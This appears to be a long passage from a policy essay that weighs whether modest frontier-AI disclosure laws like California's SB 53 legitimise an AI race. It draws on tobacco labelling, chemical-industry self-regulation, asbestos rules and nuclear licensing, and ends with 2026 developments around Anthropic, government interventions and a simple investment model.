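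The act also did not stop governments from going further. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019. California has banned menthol cigarettes, and the town of Brookline, Massachusetts, has banned tobacco sales to anyone born in 2000 or later. Congress seems unlikely to have done more without the act, since it had refused for years before 2009 to give the FDA any authority over tobacco.

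Philip Morris also cited regulation in its defense in court, but judges were mostly unpersuaded. After the Justice Department sued the major cigarette companies for racketeering in 1999, Philip Morris pointed to its support for FDA regulation as proof that it had changed. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler nonetheless found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. After the 2009 act passed, the companies asked her to lift her orders, arguing that FDA oversight now made further fraud unlikely. She declined, and an appeals court agreed with her in 2012. From 2017 the companies had to run newspaper and television statements admitting, among other things, that they had designed cigarettes to be more addictive.

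Most of what the public knows about the industry's conduct came from lawsuits. The 1998 settlements with the states forced companies to release internal documents that eventually ran to an estimated 40 million pages, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Kessler relied heavily on such records, and Congress cited her findings when it wrote the 2009 act. That act also requires companies to report the harmful chemicals in their products to the FDA, which must publish the information in a form that doesn't mislead people, according to *Communicating Tobacco Product Information to the Public* (Berman, Byron and colleagues, 2017). These reports are useful, but a list of chemicals would never have revealed what executives were saying to each other. If the 1969 act had also blocked claims of fraud and conspiracy, as two justices believed it did, some of the lawsuits that exposed those conversations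 might have failed.

### How far tobacco resembles frontier AI

The labelling laws are the closest match. They required disclosure, did not restrict the product itself, and replaced stricter rules that were coming. A federal AI act that required safety frameworks and displaced state law would follow the same pattern, and the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 came close to it. SB 53 does not follow the pattern, because it neither blocks stricter state laws nor shields developers in court. The history of the 1969 clause also suggests that a vague preemption clause may protect companies in ways its drafters never discussed.

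The 2009 act is a worse match for SB 53, since the FDA can keep new cigarettes off the market and require changes to existing ones. Those powers make the act restrictive by the definition used for AI laws. Critics who cite Philip Morris's support for the act as a warning about reporting laws are comparing a disclosure duty with something closer to the licensing regime they would prefer. Still, the company's reasons for supporting the act resemble some of the possible motives of AI developers. Philip Morris expected regulation anyway, preferred to help write it, and wanted to distinguish itself from less popular competitors.

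The tobacco case can't test whether legitimacy speeds up a race. Cigarette makers compete to sell a product that has barely changed in a century, and a better reputation helps them sell more of it, whereas AI developers compete to build something that doesn't exist yet. A reassured public might buy more AI subscriptions, which would pay for more chips, but the link to faster development is less direct.

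The victims differ too. Smoking mainly kills smokers, usually after decades, and the jury in the Cipollone case could hold a smoker partly responsible for her own illness. Someone who dies in an attack on a hospital's computers has accepted no such risk, so a published warning would protect a developer less. But because smoking does its harm slowly, courts and legislatures had half a century to correct the bargains of the 1960s. They might not have that long with a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

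The largest difference between cigarettes and frontier AI is how much is known about the dangers. More than 7,000 publications had examined smoking and health by the time the Surgeon General's committee began work in 1962. Officials didn't need reports from the companies to learn that cigarettes were deadly, so a modest law that delayed stronger action could add little knowledge to make up for the delay. With frontier AI, governments are still unsure which dangers are real and how close they are, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. Information from a reporting law is therefore worth more than it would have been for cigarettes in 1965, provided the law gets the companies to reveal it.

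## Chemicals and nuclear power: two further precedents

Industrial chemicals are a closer precedent for frontier AI than cigarettes are, because in the 1970s nobody had tested most of the substances on the American market for long-term harm, and manufacturers held much of the information that did exist. The industry has since operated under both a weak federal law and a safety code it wrote itself. The government first sponsored nuclear power and later regulated it so strictly that many people blame the rules for ending the industry's growth.

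### A safety code without an iron fist

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it. The programme had started in Canada a few years earlier, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

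The American code contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as emergency planning and pollution. It specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. For instance, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and could do so by redesigning a production line or using less office paper. SB 53 similarly lists the headings of a safety framework and leaves the contents to the developer.

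But companies can be fined for violating SB 53, whereas Responsible Care had almost no enforcement. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, without any required outside check. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

To find out whether the code worked, King and Lenox used the emissions that American factories must report to the federal government. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members made up only 130 to 160 of the companies but owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up the releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity:

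E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆,

where e is the number of pounds released and w is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally emit, and scored each company by how far its plants were above or below that figure.

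Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the pace picked up after 1990, but only among non-members. Members' slower improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. They were therefore more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm.

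A company may also join because it expects to have trouble cleaning up, in which case its poor record is weak evidence about the code's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from this reason for joining by looking at a company's other plants. If local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to belong to the programme, but that pressure doesn't directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner. So if plants like the one in Louisiana do worse when their owners face such pressure elsewhere, membership is probably responsible. Their final estimate, from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time. The method assumes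 that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not always be true.

King and Lenox suggest that a code like this can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike and by letting a member say after an accident that it followed accepted practice. This is much the same as the certification effect that critics expect from AI safety frameworks.

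### What outside certification changed

The industry responded to the criticism. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted its spokesman as saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a security programme with third-party verification. The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

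Later studies found little sign of that improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, although serious accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement would be easy to miss. The industry's own account, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017, but that fall is hard to interpret without knowing how non-members' emissions changed.

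These results are discouraging for Illinois's AI audits, which will also check companies against standards they wrote themselves. A plant can follow all its procedures and pass this kind of audit without reducing its emissions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who studied confidential industry documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it failed within about a year of the association adopting the code. In November 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require strict controls on nearly 190 hazardous pollutants, many of which chemical plants emit.

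### 62,000 chemicals and five restrictions

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was stronger on paper. It let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require tests of a chemical, limit its use or ban it. But about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without showing that they were safe. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them.

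Before EPA could order tests on a chemical, it had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people might be exposed. EPA often lacked the data to make such a finding because nobody had run the tests. For a new chemical, a company had to give 90 days' notice but didn't have to do any testing first, so EPA usually predicted the chemical's toxicity from molecules with a similar structure. About 95% of these notices contained information that the company claimed was confidential, and EPA lacked the staff to challenge many of the claims.

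By 2013 the agency had restricted only five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals, according to GAO's testimony *Chemical Regulation*. Congress had ordered one of those restrictions, on the industrial chemicals called PCBs, in the act itself.

The act did produce some useful information. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* points out that the agency compiled the first national inventory of chemicals in commerce, which became the model for those of the European Union, Canada and Japan. But an inventory only lists the chemicals that companies sell, and the regulator still has to find out which ones are dangerous.

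A critic could cite this as four decades in which a weak law took the place of a strong one. But it is hard to blame the delay on the law reassuring people, since the industry's reputation collapsed in the 1980s while the act was in force. The larger obstacle was the heavy burden of proof, as the fight over asbestos shows.

### How the asbestos ban failed

The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, which causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. The 1989 rule would have phased out almost all products containing it. The EPA estimated that this would save 148 to 202 lives over thirteen years at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or very roughly $2 million to $5 million a life. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

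The statute required EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. The court read this to mean that EPA had to begin with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and work out its costs and benefits, then do the same for each stricter option. EPA could impose a ban only if no milder option would protect people adequately. Instead, EPA had compared no further regulation under the act with an end to asbestos manufacture, and had not evaluated the options in between.

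The judges had some reasonable complaints. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives by EPA's own count, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. EPA had also declined to weigh the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which cause cancer too. But EPA counted only lives saved before 2000, which made the ban look worse than it was, because asbestos diseases take decades to develop.

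The ruling's treatment of workplace rules matters most for the charge. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had been tightening limits on asbestos dust while EPA prepared its ban. The court held that EPA should have compared the ban with a workplace that used the best available controls, because assuming weaker controls inflated the ban's benefits. So the more effective the weaker rules could be, the harder it was to justify the ban. This resembles the charge's third premise, except that nobody in the case had to believe that the asbestos companies were acting responsibly. The milder rules didn't have to exist either, because the court would have asked about labels whether or not anyone had required them.

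That November, the Fifth Circuit clarified that the ban survived only for products that companies had already stopped making, importing and processing. The act came to look like a "dead letter" (Rothschild 2024), and EPA did not try to ban another chemical under it for many years.

### The reform of 2016 and its first decade

The chemical industry eventually supported a stronger law, partly because state rules differed. The 1976 act mostly left states free to regulate chemicals that EPA hadn't dealt with, and many did. Large manufacturers objected to the resulting patchwork, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. Congress passed the stronger law in 2016 by large bipartisan majorities, with the American Chemistry Council's backing.

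The reform removed the "least burdensome" test. EPA must now review existing chemicals on a schedule and decide, without considering cost, whether they are dangerous. It can order tests without first writing a regulation, and it must make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale. In return, the industry got broader preemption of state law. Once EPA has acted on a chemical, states generally can't restrict it for the same risks and uses, and they face limits on new restrictions while EPA is studying a high-priority chemical.

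In 2024 EPA used the law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) lists these uses as certain brakes, gaskets, and the filters that some plants use to make chlorine. EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but stopped that July. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first ban, dismissed every challenge to the second. It did so because no challenger had properly shown a personal stake in the case, and it did not decide whether EPA had justified the ban.

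But in September 2026 the same court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the risk finding behind it. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to affect the whole programme, because the judges criticized the agency's methods for assessing risk. The Senate is also considering changes to the act. More than 30 scientists and health advocates say these changes would put children in danger, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

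So a strong law eventually followed the weak one, partly because the weak one had left states free to act. California's and Illinois's AI acts could have a similar effect on Congress. But the improvement took forty years, and courts can still undo much of it.

### A nuclear regulator that also promoted reactors

Nuclear power began with much closer ties between the industry and its regulator. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. In 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers said they had too little information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, would not endanger the public. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway. Labour unions sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. The reactor suffered a partial meltdown in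 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Companies were also reluctant to build reactors without protection from lawsuits. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst conceivable accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property, while private insurers would cover only $60 million a plant. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited the total liability for an accident to $560 million. Victims of the worst accident could therefore have recovered at most

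$560 million / $7 billion = 8%

of their property losses, unless Congress voted them more. When opponents of two nuclear plants, one in North Carolina and one in South Carolina, challenged the limit, the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. The Court accepted a finding that the company probably couldn't have completed and run the plants without it. This is unusually direct evidence that legal protection can help a dangerous industry to grow. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065, although reactor owners now fund most of a much larger pool.

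The same act, written to help the industry, contained a procedural rule that later became one of the main ways to resist it. Partly because of the dispute over Fermi 1, Congress required the AEC to publish its advisers' reports and to hold public hearings on reactor applications. The hearings changed little at first because few people objected to reactors in the 1950s. By the 1970s, opponents were using them to question designs, call experts and delay permits.

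Distrust of the AEC's double role grew, and in 1974 Congress abolished the agency. The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and a predecessor of the Department of Energy took over promotion. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

### Why companies stopped ordering reactors

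A company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so a rule change during construction could force it to redo finished work. In 1971, an appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to weigh a reactor's environmental effects itself, even if nobody at the hearing raised them. Licensing largely stopped for about a year and a half while the AEC rewrote its procedures.

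After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the NRC stopped issuing full operating licences for about a year. It then issued further rules requiring changes to control rooms, better training of operators, and plans for evacuating the surrounding area. The evacuation requirement kept the Shoreham reactor on Long Island from ever running commercially. The county and state governments refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion compared with an original estimate of about $70 million.

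After the accident, the industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox note that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing risk. Companies ran it, as they ran Responsible Care, but the NRC could punish a plant that ignored it. The institute twice passed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

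Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973. They cancelled every reactor they ordered after that year, and they ordered none between 1978 and the late 2000s. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulation. He pointed to Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, whose reactors cost $146 per kilowatt of capacity when completed in 1970–71 and $1,880 when completed in 1985–87. Consumer prices rose less than threefold, so the real cost rose more than fourfold. Cohen attributed a fourfold increase to "regulatory ratcheting", in which regulators kept adding requirements without removing earlier ones.

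Delay was expensive even when a new rule required little extra construction. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 12% for an unfinished reactor, for example, would owe about $240 million more in interest for each year of delay.

Other evidence suggests that regulation was only part of the cause. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their builders' estimates, excluding interest. Even those begun in 1966 and 1967, before most of the new rules, cost about twice as much as planned. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs nearly tripled between American reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, even among reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident can't explain that increase, though earlier rules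 might.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the costs item by item. They found that "soft" costs such as engineering and the supervision of workers accounted for more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987, and that safety rules only partly explained the rising cost of the buildings that enclose reactors. Regulation may still have contributed to the soft costs, because rules can also create work for engineers and supervisors. But Georgia's two newest reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, even though the builders used a newer procedure that combined the two licences. Poor management and inexperienced suppliers evidently matter a great deal.

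The timing also suggests that Three Mile Island did not cause the fall in reactor orders, which had dropped to a handful a year by 1975, four years before the accident. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew less than half as fast as before, and utilities cancelled many coal plants too. Regulation probably made reactors a much worse investment, but orders would have fallen sharply even without it.

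This history is encouraging for people who want to slow AI, because nuclear power lost its political protection within twenty years despite official sponsorship and a liability limit. But nuclear power was licensed from the start, so its history isn't evidence that a disclosure law will grow into a restrictive one. The outcome also wasn't clearly good, since utilities burned coal in place of some of the cancelled reactors, and coal smoke has killed far more people than American nuclear power has.

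### Which features went with restraint

| Feature | Where it applied | What went with it | American frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies write the standards | Responsible Care | Members cut emissions no faster than non-members | Safety frameworks in all three states |
| A limit on liability | Nuclear power from 1957 | Companies built reactors they might have refused to build | None in the state acts |
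| One agency promotes and regulates | Nuclear power until 1975 | The AEC approved a reactor its advisers doubted | None in the states, but the FRONTIER Act would use the Commerce Department |
| The government must prove that milder rules would fail | Chemicals until 2016 | A court struck down most of the asbestos ban | None, because the state acts give no power to ban |
| A licence | Nuclear power | Few obstacles before 1971, long delays afterwards | None, though New York and Illinois require registration |
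| Independent inspection backed by penalties | Nuclear power after 1979 | The NRC shut down a plant | Illinois audits from 2028, against the developer's own standards |
| Public hearings | Nuclear power | Opponents delayed permits | None |

By this comparison, SB 53 shares one feature with the cases of legitimation and none with the cases of restraint. The Commerce Department entry deserves more attention because part of that department's job is to help American business. An AI regulator inside it could therefore face the same conflict as the AEC, even with a separate under secretary in charge of security.

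The table can't show which features caused the outcomes. Nuclear power had a promotional regulator and a liability limit at the same time, and later had inspections, hearings and hostile public opinion together. With so few industries, almost any feature could be decisive. Licensing also had very different effects under the AEC and the NRC, so its effects seem to depend heavily on who grants the licence.

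Another problem is that both sides choose precedents whose outcomes they already know. Critics of modest AI rules cite tobacco because cigarette companies kept selling for decades after the first warning labels, and defenders cite nuclear power because the industry stopped growing. A fair test would choose hazardous products without regard to what happened later, then compare those that got a weak rule first with those that got none. Without such a test, we can't tell whether weak rules delayed strong ones or whether strong ones would have taken a long time anyway.

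Asbestos at least shows that a weak rule can come before a ban. American regulators limited workers' exposure from the early 1970s, but the last imports became illegal only under the 2024 rule. By then asbestos use had fallen by more than 99% from its peak, largely because of lawsuits and the fear of them. Europe also began with partial measures. In 1983 the European Community banned the sale of one especially dangerous type and required labels on other asbestos products, and in 1999 the European Union adopted a ban on nearly all remaining uses. Unlike American regulators, European regulators did not have to prove to a court that nothing milder than a ban would work.

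## Whether the race depends on regulatory approval at all

An American utility couldn't build a reactor without a licence, and some probably wouldn't have built one without a limit on their liability. AI developers needed neither. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its rivals had been trying to catch up for three years when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Defenders of modest rules can fairly ask how a law could legitimize a race that started without it. If developers never needed approval, reassuring the public can't make them race more, and the third and fourth premises of the charge are much weaker.

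### What drives the race

Revenue is the most obvious driver of the race. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In its October IPO prospectus, the company acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

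Capital is plentiful too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's fundraising before its initial public offering at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, the largest initial offering on record, and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day.

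Anthropic has promised to spend much more money than it has. Mills counted $750 billion in computing commitments in the prospectus, and the same Fortune article reports that a filing a week later put all future spending commitments at about $895 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's own customers can cut back fairly quickly. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing better models, whether or not legislators approve.

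Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is getting AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't manage this. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally, though a month later Amodei announced the six-week training delay.

Some of those rivals are Chinese, and a framework filed in California has no obvious effect on how fast they work. The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between the two countries' systems had earlier shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Two House committee chairmen report that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from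 House chairmen*, 2026). Anthropic warns investors that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster (quoted in Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026).

For most of this period Washington wanted speed as well. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that heavy regulation could destroy the young AI industry. Abiri, who quotes the speech, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He thinks it fails even as a security policy, because a lead of only months can't justify a permanent loss of safety. Federal policy has since become less consistent. In June 2026 companies were waiting to learn whether President Trump would make them share new models with officials before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). By October Anthropic listed a White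 House framework for models awaiting deployment as a business risk.

All this shows that regulatory approval didn't start the race and isn't its main cause. But the charge requires only that approval cause some extra racing. Anthropic's value more than quadrupled between February and November 2026, during the first year of SB 53. Revenue growth explains the rise well enough without the law, though a critic could wonder whether the law helped.

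The history of federal policy also complicates the claim that the race needs no political support. Companies have spent years telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China. In 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. This lobbying suggests that political permission matters to the companies. American politicians probably see the race as legitimate more because of patriotism than because of safety paperwork, so a reporting law adds a second justification to one that already worked.

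### Who could withhold approval

Developers depend on many people who could refuse them something. The right-hand column is a judgement about how much complying with a law like SB 53 would help.

| Who decides | What they could do | Whether compliance would help |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and the White House | Block a model or halt development | Possibly, if they accept reporting as a substitute |
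| Courts | Award damages or order a halt | A little |
| Local authorities | Refuse or delay a data centre | Hardly at all |
| Government buyers | Cancel contracts | It depends on the administration |
| Corporate customers | Buy elsewhere or demand better terms | Somewhat |
| Insurers | Refuse cover or charge more | Somewhat, if reports help them estimate the risk |
| Investors | Pay less for shares | Mainly if it makes a ban less likely |
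| Recruits | Work for a rival | Hardly, since every large developer must comply |

Anthropic's prospectus is the best single source on these channels. It devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Because lawyers list even remote dangers to keep shareholders from later claiming they weren't warned, a mention shows only that the company thought a risk worth disclosing. The government's two interventions in 2026 are better evidence.

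### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the related cybersecurity model Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

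The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported one, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

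Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations together spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards. SB 53 doesn't require anything like this. The US government still restricted the model because of one worrying report. This is evidence against the third premise, because the developer's visible care didn't protect it, even though the government had taken part.

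The end of the episode fits the premise much better. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the restriction. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and fix security risks, and to work on standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This is the closest recent case to the exchange that critics describe, because the promises resemble an incremental rule and the government lifted a restriction after receiving them.

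It is still an imperfect example. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls after reviewing its security concerns, so officials may have relented because of what they learned about the model, and the promises may have mattered little. The order also restricted who could use two finished models but didn't forbid Anthropic from training another. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research. If he is right, an assurance that the government won't intervene again would be worth something to every developer.

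### The Pentagon dispute

The other intervention punished a developer for caution. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages others from relying on a supplier.

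Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, which the government had also made under a second law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

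So government buyers can withdraw approval, but a safety framework wouldn't have won it back, because the administration wanted a supplier that set fewer limits. Anthropic's support for AI regulation may even count against it in Washington. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in contracts or staff visas. The company also said it expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out.

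The company has kept growing despite losing federal business, as its third-quarter revenue shows. It is more worried about the indirect effects, warning that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whichever side wins, and that other customers might delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

### A suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors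 that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The suit could directly test whether compliance protects a developer in court. The defendants might argue that California's legislature has already considered these dangers and chose disclosure over a ban. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges can't use the unfair competition law to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted, but it distinguished permitting something from merely failing to prohibit it. This defence looks fairly weak because SB 53 requires developers to publish certain information and doesn't grant them permission to build anything.

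A licence would be a much better defence, because it would show that the state had permitted a particular model. The restrictive rule critics want could therefore protect a developer more than SB 53 does in a case like this one. A judge might also decline to halt an industry for reasons unrelated to compliance, such as a belief that Congress should make such a large decision.

### Customers, insurers and local permits

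Corporate customers mostly want a model that keeps working and doesn't get them into trouble. Since the Fable 5 order, they may also have to check the nationality of the people who use their AI tools, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists damaged trust among business customers, legal liability and slower releases as likely consequences of a safety failure. A purchasing department might well ask whether a supplier complies with SB 53, but it would ask the same of the supplier's rivals. Compliance would therefore affect how much businesses spend on frontier AI more than which developer they choose.

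Anthropic warns that a catastrophe caused by AI could be too big for any one insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". A better reputation for an AI developer can't give insurers the capacity to cover such a loss. Incident reports might help insurers price smaller losses, although the state keeps those reports confidential.

Opponents could probably slow the race most directly through data-centre permits, since delaying a building means fewer chips in use. The evidence for this is thin. 0dev's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, a short unsigned summary, reports that investors questioned the company's finance chief about infrastructure delays and that the prospectus mentions local opposition to data centres. Residents tend to object to noise, water use and electricity bills, none of which would be addressed by a published plan for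 preventing biological attacks.

### Investors and recruits

Investors seem to care much less about how safe a company looks than about whether a government will stop it. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the company's changing promises, points out that Anthropic's value rose by more than $900 billion while the lower scores were public. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause and raised $30 billion.

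An actual ban got more attention. The forecaster FutureSearch estimated how the Fable 5 order would affect Anthropic's share offering. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days after listing rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch therefore treated a government ban mainly as something that made the bad outcomes worse. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they fit what investors did in November. They bought $81 billion of shares a week after the nonprofits asked a court to halt frontier development, and by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price (Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). Most of them must have thought a lasting halt was unlikely.

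By Anthropic's account, recruits respond to safety practices more than investors do. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take more interest in the practice. Semafor reports that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House improved its standing with engineers. The same decision can therefore lose a company the government's approval and gain it recruits. Complying with SB 53 gives a large developer no such advantage over another in recruiting engineers, because both have to comply.

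### When a lower chance of being stopped changes a decision

A simple model shows when approval could affect whether a developer builds. Let V be the commercial prize, C the cost of building, and q the chance that a government or court stops the project before it earns anything. A developer that cares only about its average return invests if

(1 − q)V > C.

Take V = 1,000 and C = 600. If a law lowers q from 0.10 to 0.05, the expected prize rises from 900 to 950. Both figures are well above 600, so the developer would have built anyway. If the law lowers q from 0.45 to 0.35, the expected prize rises from 550 to 650, and a developer that would have stayed out now builds. The tipping point is

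q = 1 − C/V = 0.40,

and reassurance changes the decision only if it carries q from one side of this point to the other.

The charge therefore gains force as a real halt becomes likelier. Nobody publishes a reliable estimate of q for frontier AI, but the November share sale suggests that investors put it well below 40%. If that is right, SB 53 isn't causing anyone to build today who otherwise wouldn't. It might do so later, if Congress came close to passing something like Schiff's approval requirement or the ban that Sanders and Casar propose while legislators were still reassured by compliance. Those conditions are hard to meet together, because a halt is most likely to become plausible after a frightening incident, which would also do the most to destroy that reassurance.

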